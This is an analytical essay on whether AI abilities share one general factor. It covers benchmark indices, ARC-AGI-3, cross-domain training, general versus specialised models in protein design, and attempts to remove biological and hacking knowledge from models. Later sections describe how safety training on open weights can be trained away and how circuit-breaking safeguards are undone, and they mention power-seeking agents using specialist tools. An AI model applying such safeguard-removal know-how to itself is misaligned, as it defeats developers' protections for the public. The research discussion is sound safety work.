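C is the model's index, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the curve. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's index to 130 and GPT-5's to 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, these models would be expected to score 27% and 73%. The formula uses the same C for every benchmark, which amounts to assuming that models differ along a single dimension. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index despite being very capable in its own domain.

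The single dimension fits well but not perfectly. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captures about half of the variance in the scores behind the index. Models score high on a second component, of borderline significance, if they are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

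The essay then describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, so developers have to work on each one separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

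Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component is barely distinguishable from noise, and Epoch filled many gaps in the data with estimates from similar models. The two worlds are also extremes, and a world of overlapping abilities, as in Thomson's model, would lie between them.

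Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not prepared them for. If the scores still followed the general dimension, that would be evidence for the deep world. This test is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. The choice of benchmarks is also biased, because those on which the best models do badly attract the most attention. Developers' spending on practice tasks for particular industries further hints at the contingent world, though such training might still transfer widely.

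Rapid self-improvement would be easier in the deep world. In the contingent world, an AI would need data and practice tasks for each skill it trained into its successor, and those are easier to produce for programming than for persuasion or laboratory work. AI could still become broadly capable in the contingent world, as Epoch expects, as long as developers keep paying for each improvement.

### Humans and models on the same four scales

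A single index works badly for comparing humans with AI models, because which of them scores higher can depend on the test. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in tests such as ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models have shown the opposite pattern.

In August 2026, researchers extended Epoch's index from one axis to four and added groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts. They named the axes after the benchmarks that defined them most clearly: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge, close to skilled generalists on agentic tasks, and still below experts on fluid intelligence.

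These positions are uncertain because only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score. At first, repeated runs of the same analysis produced different sets of axes. The researchers then added two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as less expert people at every skill and that each new model in a series probably improves on the last. With these assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes, but four still placed the human groups differently, especially on agentic tasks. Nobody had run the newest models on the benchmarks that define the fourth axis, so the apparent human lead on that axis is based on a comparison with older models.

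Four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one, which is good evidence that one dimension is not enough to describe the scores of humans and models together. But the number four is partly the researchers' choice, and the axes need not correspond to four mechanisms.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure adaptability, which was thought to be a major weakness of language models. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* shows scores rising to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July.

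In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level.

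Memory settings had made a similar difference to an older model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard software with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%.

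ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed even with the standard software. But the human players remembered what they had just been thinking, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison fairer. Either way, the score measures a model together with its memory, so the same model can look adaptable or not depending on the software around it.

This progress shows that language models can learn unfamiliar games efficiently. It provides less evidence about whether the ability is deep. The main scores come from unpublished games, which makes memorisation unlikely, but developers could prepare models on the public games and similar ones. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is far more open-ended.

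The gains also vary between models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, which consists of visual puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on it and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3 they scored 2.6% and 72.4%. Part of this gap could arise because scores rise steeply with ability or because the models had different memory settings, but it is still a reason for caution about predicting performance on one kind of reasoning from performance on another.

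### Training in one domain and testing in others

With models, unlike people, researchers can easily change one ability and see what happens to the others. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 trained a model with reinforcement learning in one domain and tested it in others.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes such tests on Qwen-32B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. Training in other domains substantially improved its performance in mathematics, programming and science, but mostly on easier benchmarks. The model improved little or not at all on harder ones, including a competition mathematics test, a demanding programming test and ARC-AGI.

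*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports a weaker effect in two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. After training on mathematics, they kept or slightly improved their scores on general reasoning and programming, which is much less improvement than we would expect in the deep world. Some researchers deliberately try to strengthen transfer. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes agents that trained only on mathematical problems but used a standard format for tools, to make what they learned easier to apply in other domains.

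Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied both the prompts used to train a model and the source of its rewards, which was either a program that checks answers or a reward model, a second network that rates their quality. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics with checked answers. Progress on open-ended tasks, however, required a reward model and was greater when the prompts were more open-ended. With the checking program, gains on these tasks levelled off regardless of the prompts.

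Training on chat improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, probably because the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and the later training made it better at using what it knew. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* reaches the same conclusion about its own results. Similarly, telling students to check their work could raise their marks in many subjects without teaching them any of those subjects. This explanation would also account for why scores rose on easy tests but mostly not on hard ones.

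The experiments suggest that skills are neither fully independent nor all improved by the same training. However, they used fairly small models, and leading developers train much larger ones for much longer. A stricter experiment would train copies of one model in different domains with equal amounts of computation, then test them in a domain that was missing from pretraining. The present results suggest that if an AI rapidly improved its own abilities in mathematics and programming, the progress would partly carry over to other work, but they give little reason to expect equal progress on the hardest tasks in other fields.

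### Uneven abilities

Models whose benchmark scores show a strong general factor can still fail at tasks people find easy. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the player has to find a token hidden in one of several boxes without reopening boxes that cannot contain it. After each success, the token moves to a new box.

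Eleven people who could see a record of their earlier moves scored an average of 0.98 out of 1. Some models with the same record scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. Adding a text description that contained no new information to the pictures raised GPT-5's score in one condition from 0.63 to 0.99. People without the record mainly struggled to remember their moves, whereas the models struggled to use information they already had. On text versions of the three tests, the best models equalled or exceeded the human range. The human sample was very small, but the difference between pictures and text was large.

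If all the models shared this weakness, it would not affect the general factor, because lowering every model's score on picture tests by the same amount would leave the correlations unchanged. A general factor in AI is therefore weak evidence about whether AI has the same balance of abilities as humans.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that uneven performance does not by itself refute generality, although critics often cite such failures as proof that a system is not generally intelligent. Humans are uneven too. We recognise a friend's face at a glance but cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in our heads, which a pocket calculator does instantly. A machine with the reverse abilities would make mistakes that look absurd to us, as ours would by its standards. A system can have broad abilities and still fail in a few surprising ways, so critics have to show that the failures cover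 a large share of the tasks people care about.

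## A general model against specialised models in protein design

A general model can be competent in a domain and still perform worse than a system built only for that domain. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this to be the rule. They predict that an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry will not fold proteins as well as a specialist does. Their example of a specialist is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence.

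Goldfeder and colleagues give two reasons for the prediction besides the no-free-lunch theorem, which does not support it: limited resources and interference between tasks (negative transfer). If two tasks share parameters, training on one may change those parameters in a way that makes the model worse at the other. Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception for a generalist that specialises internally.

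The argument from resources works only if the generalist and the specialist have similar resources, which they rarely do. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of computation on a general model and 2% of that goes to proteins. That is 20 units, four times as much as a laboratory uses if it puts all 5 of its units into a specialist. The exception for generalists with specialised parts also makes the prediction hard to refute, because any win by a generalist can be attributed to such a part.

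Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, measured interference directly. They trained Qwen, a general language model, to work with a ready-made structure predictor that receives information about a protein only through Qwen's internal states. After the protein training, Qwen's accuracy on 350 questions from a broad academic test fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, a loss of about 25 questions. More ordinary text in the training might have prevented some of this loss. The result shows that learning about proteins harmed the model's general ability. It does not show the predicted effect, that general knowledge makes a model worse at proteins.

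Besides competing with a specialised model, a general model can use it as a tool, or developers can train the general model further until it becomes a specialist itself.

### What GPT-6 did and what it left to specialists

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines which other molecules the protein binds to. Many medicines work by binding to a target in the body, so researchers want to design small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a target. They usually design a shape that fits the target, choose a sequence that should fold into that shape, and then screen the candidates by computer, because making and testing each one in a laboratory is slow and expensive.

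Specialised programs exist for each of these steps. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023) introduced one that designs protein shapes. RFdiffusion starts from random positions and refines them step by step into a plausible protein. To make it design proteins that bind to a chosen target, its developers trained it further on known pairs of bound proteins and marked some of the places on the target where the new protein should attach. Laboratories using earlier methods had to test thousands of designs in each campaign.

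On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, together with a preprint. It reports that GPT-6 models can design protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and code. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how a model designed a protein to bind IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction.

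In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed only the proteins' shapes. A specialised network, SolubleMPNN, supplied the amino-acid sequences, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, screened the candidates (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*). OpenAI's partner Onava then made and tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. All five targets had at least one hit: 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA.

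A second experiment tested GPT-6.2 on the job that SolubleMPNN had done. The model received known protein structures and wrote new sequences for them. Faisal reports that 85% of its designs for MDM2 and 62% of those for VEGF-A bound their targets. When it redesigned the binding loops of small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions bound. These rates are much higher partly because each design started from a protein that already bound the target. But GPT-6.2 did more than copy, since its VEGF-A sequences typically differed from the original in half their amino acids.

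### Why the hit rates are hard to compare

RFdiffusion's developers reported a hit rate of 19% in 2023, also on five targets, well above OpenAI's 10.9%. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replies that hit rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen designs before testing them and on what they count as binding. The two sets of targets also overlapped only in part, and some targets are much easier than others, with IL-17A alone accounting for more than half of OpenAI's hits.

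In both studies, separate specialised networks chose the sequences and screened the designs, so neither rate measures the quality of the shapes alone. OpenAI's screening tools were also newer, which should have helped GPT-6.2. A fair comparison would use the same targets, sequence network, screening and laboratory for both shape designers.

Computer tests make it easier to give general and specialised models the same task. OpenAI ran 14 kinds of computer test, according to oaoage's Japanese summary, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). The table gives some of the results that oaoage and Faisal report.

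| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Design a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a specified overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule fits into a protein, PoseBusters test | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| The same task on the Scarpino dataset | 92% | 60% |
| Predict a protein's structure from its sequence (1 is a perfect match) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

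The 43.7% in the top row is the score of an unreleased OpenAI research model, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Not all the specialised models were the newest, since RFdiffusion already has successors. OpenAI warns that its models may have memorised some of the answers, because the protein structures in the tests were public. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes an earlier OpenAI protein model, cautions that computer tests of such models often have limited value because nobody knows whether better scores lead to better results in the laboratory.

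Goldfeder and colleagues had structure prediction in mind, and their prediction holds there by a wide margin. OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38, and a score below about 0.5 usually means that the predicted fold is entirely wrong. Design probably differs because many answers are acceptable, so a designer can pick a regular shape whose geometry a short program can calculate. A natural protein has one main structure, which results from many weak interactions, and specialised predictors learn to recognise the resulting patterns from large collections of known proteins.

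General models are improving quickly at some protein design tasks. oaoage gives scores of 0.41 for GPT-5.6 and 0.57 for GPT-6.2 on a test of ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability. General models have also begun to replace specialised models at designing shapes, although specialised models still do much of the remaining work.

### A general model that directs specialists

Three months before OpenAI's study, Anthropic tested a different division of labour. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns in which two Claude models worked for 24 to 48 hours with no human input into design decisions. The models read about each target, chose a binding site, installed and ran open-source design programs, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories tested the designs.

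| Step | OpenAI's first experiment | Anthropic's campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Designing shapes | GPT-6.2 | Ten specialised programs, including RFdiffusion |
| Choosing amino acids | SolubleMPNN | Mostly SolubleMPNN |
| Predicting which designs will bind | Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 | Mainly ESMFold2 and Protenix v2 |

Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, with hits on 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Of Claude's 90 designs for each target, 54 (60%) bound VEGF-A and 49 (54%) bound IL-7Rα. If OpenAI divided its 322 designs evenly among its targets, its rates on these two were about 12% and 5%. The comparison is rough because the laboratories and the definitions of binding differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that in late 2026 a general model designed better binders by running specialised programs than by doing part of those programs' work itself.

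Claude contributed mainly planning and labour. Anthropic's instructions ran to about 16,000 words, a third of them scientific guidance, and required Claude to try seven particular shape designers on every target. Claude mostly followed the specialised predictors' score when ranking its designs, and its ranking identified the binders only about as well as that score did. The ability to judge a protein therefore came largely from the specialised models. Running them well is still valuable. On a target called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 entries in an open competition. This was not a controlled comparison, because the competition had different rules and budgets.

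The campaigns also bear on the argument from limited resources. On the same 13 targets, Claude Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 37% when it worked on one target at a time and 27% when it worked on all of them in a single session. It also had 2.8 times as much computing budget per target when it worked on one at a time, so Shanehsazzadeh cannot tell whether the narrower focus or the larger budget raised the hit rate. Neither explanation requires a specialised model, since the same general model did the work both times.

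### The same contest in programming

By early 2025, general models had come closer to replacing specialised ones in programming than in protein design. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compares OpenAI's general reasoning model, o1, with o1-ioi, a version trained further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. OpenAI's engineers also designed a strategy for o1-ioi by hand. For each part of a problem, the system generated 10,000 candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, and picked up to 50 to submit.

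The specialisation helped. On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, the further training raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 1,807, and the strategy raised it to 2,214. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field.

OpenAI later gave the same olympiad problems to o3, a newer general model, without the hand-designed strategy. Under the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored 396 points, well above the gold medal threshold. Its Codeforces rating was 2,724. During training, o3 had developed its own method of checking solutions, which was to write a simple, slow program for a problem and compare its output with that of the fast program it would submit.

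The specialist clearly beat o1, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect, but it then lost to o3, the next general model, which also made the engineers' strategy unnecessary. But o3 had much more reinforcement learning, including on programming, so the result doesn't show that generality itself was an advantage. An o3 with its own olympiad training might have done better still.

### Olympiad mathematics

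Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was more specialised than o1-ioi. It searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

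A year later DeepMind instead entered a version of Gemini, its general language model. It solved five of the six problems in ordinary mathematical prose within the students' time limit and scored 35 points, enough for gold. An experimental general model from OpenAI also scored 35.

With general models, DeepMind no longer needed its specialist system, AlphaProof, to compete. Specialised systems were still competitive, however. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. DeepMind had also trained its version of Gemini further on worked solutions and given it general hints on how to approach olympiad problems, so the general model's success involved some specialisation. Translation into Lean was no longer necessary, although Lean still has the advantage that a computer can verify the finished proof.

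### Why some specialists survive

Chess engines have a larger lead over language models. In August 2025, o3 won a chess tournament for language models on Google's Kaggle platform. Magnus Carlsen, commenting on the final, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. The chess engine Stockfish is rated above 3,500. Later language models may play much better, but their developers have little reason to match Stockfish, which is free, runs on a phone and can supply a language model with good moves.

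Weather forecasting is harder to fit into a language model because a global forecast starts from tens of millions of numbers for temperature, wind, humidity and pressure, and produces as many again for each later time. Networks built for forecasting learn from decades of weather records. In 2024, DeepMind reported that its forecasting network GenCast beat the leading conventional forecast on 97% of the measures in its test. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that conventional forecast, has run its own AI system since February 2025.

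The main competitor of these networks has been physical simulation rather than general AI. The examples of chess and weather therefore support using specialised models as tools. Even if a general model could match their accuracy, there would be no reason to replace them unless it also matched their speed and cost.

### Specialists made from general models

OpenAI also makes specialised models. Its earlier protein model, GPT-4b micro, was a small model related to its general ones and trained on proteins together with information about their evolution and function. OpenAI found that performance improved predictably with larger models and more data, as it does for general language models.

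In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, which R&D World describes as the company's first model built specifically for the life sciences. It helps researchers review literature, analyse data and use scientific databases. OpenAI adapted a general model to the field, so its developers did not have to teach the model language, programming or basic chemistry from scratch.

GPT-Rosalind had a small advantage over a general model at launch. OpenAI reported that it scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, while the general GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%. Within two months, an update added GPT-5.5's ability to write programs and use tools. A specialised model updated in this way can keep up with general models because it inherits their improvements, whereas o1-ioi remained based on an older model.

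Performance is probably only one reason OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind. The company offers it only to approved customers, and a separate model makes it easier to give laboratories biological abilities that the company would not offer to everyone. Companies may therefore keep selling specialised models even in fields where their general models are nearly as good.

### What a system can do with its tools

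Comparisons between general and specialised models mostly test how broad a system's abilities are, rather than whether those abilities share a common mechanism. They also show that breadth depends on what counts as part of the system. GPT-6.2 alone predicts protein structures poorly, but with access to ESMFold2 it predicts them as well as ESMFold2 does.

None of the four threat models requires a single network that outperforms every specialist. An agent that seeks power, or one that helps a person misuse biology, could use specialised programs for tasks it does badly. For rapid self-improvement, the programming results matter more than the protein results, because AI research consists largely of writing programs and running experiments on computers. A model can be very useful for that research and still be worse than ESMFold2 at predicting protein structures.

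If a dangerous task requires a specialised program, restricting access to that program is a possible safeguard even when people cannot restrict the general model. This would be difficult in protein design, because every design and prediction program Claude used was open-source.

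## Removing one dangerous ability from a model

Restricting access to a specialised program does not help if the general model has the dangerous skill itself. The developer can then try to keep the model from learning that skill by leaving the relevant data out of training. The skill is separable if the other abilities stay intact without it, which is also the test when researchers disable parts of a trained model. But the skill may survive, or return after a little more training, because the remaining abilities are enough to produce it. If it survives, the result is harder to interpret, because the developer may have missed some of the relevant data.

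Developers who publish a model's weights (its parameters) have a reason to remove a dangerous ability. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't recall the copies. Teaching the model an ability it never acquired is harder than training it to stop refusing.

### Filtering biology out of the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, removing different sets of documents from the training data.

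The filter started from a list of 6,178 technical terms that another language model had extracted from papers on hazardous topics. The strictest version discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8–9% of all documents. A milder version ran those documents through a small classifier and kept the ones it classified as harmless. The classifier was useful because the list alone was imprecise. In one test, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

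O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second format, they didn't show the model the options together, but compared the probability it assigned to each one. Guessing would score about 25% in either format.

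| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The unfiltered model scored an average of 14.7 points above guessing across the two formats and the filtered model 4.9 points above, so the filter removed about two-thirds of the knowledge that the questions measured. The general tests covered academic subjects, physical common sense and predicting how a passage continues. A model with a milder filter in the last phase of training scored 57.9% on them, higher than the unfiltered model, so the filtered model's half-point loss in the table is probably noise.

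The filtered models were also slow to relearn the hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of papers on the hazardous topics, and they resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

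However, the filtered models answered well when the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and supplied each abstract with its question. The filter had removed facts, but the models could still understand and use those facts when given them. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, until the researchers also retrained the models on hazardous papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right paper for the model could also read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds.

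### Filtering hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar with hacking in October 2026. Its model Kimi K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of domains, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities rose steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the mid-training data, which a model receives between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it released and kept the general programming tasks.

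Moonshot then gave an internal hacking test to the released model and to a version trained with the security material left in. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older K3 had scored 33%. The released model therefore gained 48 points over K3 without the security material, compared with 57.5 for the unfiltered version. If these scores are taken at face value, about five-sixths of the improvement came from training on other material.

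The filter may have had a larger effect than the 9.5-point drop suggests, because scores near 100% leave little room for differences. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rates on a single attempt would be about 54% and 43%. But the percentages would also fit a test with as few as 21 tasks, in which case the model failed only two more tasks with the filter than without it.

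The released model seems to have kept its programming ability. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming tasks, close to the 66.4% of Claude Opus 5.5. An unfiltered version's score on the same test would show whether the removal lowered its score.

### Facts and skills

The two results may differ because facts are easier to separate than skills. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model trained without those documents has no other source for it. A model can't work out the name of a viral protein from unrelated text such as court rulings. But hacking draws on skills such as reading code, reasoning about what a program will do and learning from failed attempts, all of which ordinary programming also requires.

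The best support for this explanation comes from *Deep Ignorance*, where the same filtered models lacked the facts but could use them when they appeared in the question. This comparison involves one set of models and one subject, whereas a comparison with Kimi involves many differences.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| When filtering began | At the start of pretraining | After pretraining |
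| What the main test measures | Recall of facts | Completing a long practical task |
| Material supplied with each task | None | The program, its source code and a hint |
| Test available to outsiders | Yes | No |

The most serious problem is that the filtering came after K3's pretraining. K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about security by then, and K3's score of 33% shows that it had learned something. The surviving ability could therefore depend partly on facts that Moonshot never removed. Size could also matter, because a larger model may learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses.

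The hacking test also supplies material with each task, which makes it more like the biology test with abstracts, on which the filtered models did well. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main scores suggest.

K3 may also be a misleading starting point. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that British and American government testers gave it an overall hacking score of 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this gap to an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic's safeguards limit what Fable does on hacking requests, so a model that imitated it could become better at programming than at hacking. If that happened, part of the jump from 33% to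 81% would be K3.1 Pro's hacking ability catching up with its general ability.

A better experiment would be to train copies of a model from scratch, filtering biology out of one copy's training data and computer security out of another's, and then test each copy with and without reference material. If the explanation is right, the first copy should lack biology ability until it receives the reference material, while the second should keep most of its hacking ability either way.

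### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on finding nearly all the dangerous documents, and any that the filter misses still train the whole model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead let the model learn the unwanted subject but confine that knowledge to parameters they can delete.

The researchers reserve a few neurons and attention heads in every layer. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, the algorithm adjusts only the reserved parameters. When the text is clearly about something else, the algorithm sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. When the text has no clear label, the algorithm can adjust all the parameters. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

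The method tolerates labelling mistakes. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the unwanted subject, unlabelled Spanish text still mainly changed the reserved parameters, because those parameters already handled Spanish.

Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia. At any level of performance on other subjects, this model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. They also measured how much biology text each model needed to relearn the subject.

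| Method | Biology text needed to relearn the subject |
|---|---|
| Deleting the reserved parameters | 92 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology only | 85 million tokens |
| Suppressing biology in a finished model | 13 million tokens |

These experiments show that a network can store a subject separately when training forces it to, but not that this happens in ordinary training. The biology experiment used encyclopedia articles, which consist mostly of facts rather than skills. The models were also tiny by current standards, although less Spanish leaked into the other parameters as Shilov and colleagues increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

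Other researchers have extended the idea. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models. During training, hazardous text changes only the routers and a set of removable experts, while general text can't use those experts. This is meant to make the original experts lose the hazardous knowledge they already hold as they learn to work without the removable ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses models with up to 32 billion parameters, but targets unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge. If someone confined a large model's hacking ability to removable parts, deleted them, and found its programming ability intact, that would be strong evidence against the distinction between facts and skills.

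### Whether developers trained their models to hack

If hacking ability follows from general programming ability, models should acquire it without any training in security. Anthropic has said this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially released only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company did not train the model on security tasks, and that its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts this kind of explanation, and in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) he suspects that Mythos was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning aimed at hacking.

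Outsiders can't check either account without access to the training data. The distinction is also blurry, because ordinary programming data contains many repairs of security flaws. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained Kimi to hack, but also reports that its reinforcement learning included security tasks. Moonshot's comparison is more informative than a company's description of its intentions. It suggests that both sides are partly right, since security training improved the score but most of the ability was there without it.

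Cybersecurity ability can grow quickly from one general model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk, the highest level in the company's safety policy. On a test built from vulnerabilities discovered in the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5% even with more generous limits. Memorised solutions to old vulnerabilities probably don't explain the gap, but security training could.

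A company can also train for the ability directly. Alibaba's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity language model that went through further pretraining, training on example answers, and reinforcement learning, with large amounts of synthetic security data.

### How much generality misuse requires

Misuse requires less generality than the other threat models, because a specialised system is enough if it provides the one thing a person is missing. XekRung is designed to help defenders, but an attacker could do harm with a similar model even if it knew nothing about medicine or law.

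Breadth makes misuse easier when a plan requires several skills. O'Brien and colleagues note that their questions test only factual knowledge, and that a real biological threat might also require a model to interpret images and use tools. General models are becoming strong in several of these areas at once. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. It scored 68% on one that covers facts only a handful of specialists know. SecureBio's scientists still had to make up for the model's weaknesses in judgement.

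A common mechanism would also make dangerous abilities appear without anyone aiming for them. CTC Sentinel (2026), the terrorism journal of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that a system that can reason like a chemist with a doctorate will also understand explosives. *Deep Ignorance* is some evidence against a general version of this argument, since its models lost hazardous facts and kept their other abilities. The argument is stronger for hacking, because programming and hacking overlap enough that it doesn't require one process behind every skill. Since benchmark scores also tend to rise together, developers have good reason to test for dangerous abilities they never trained.

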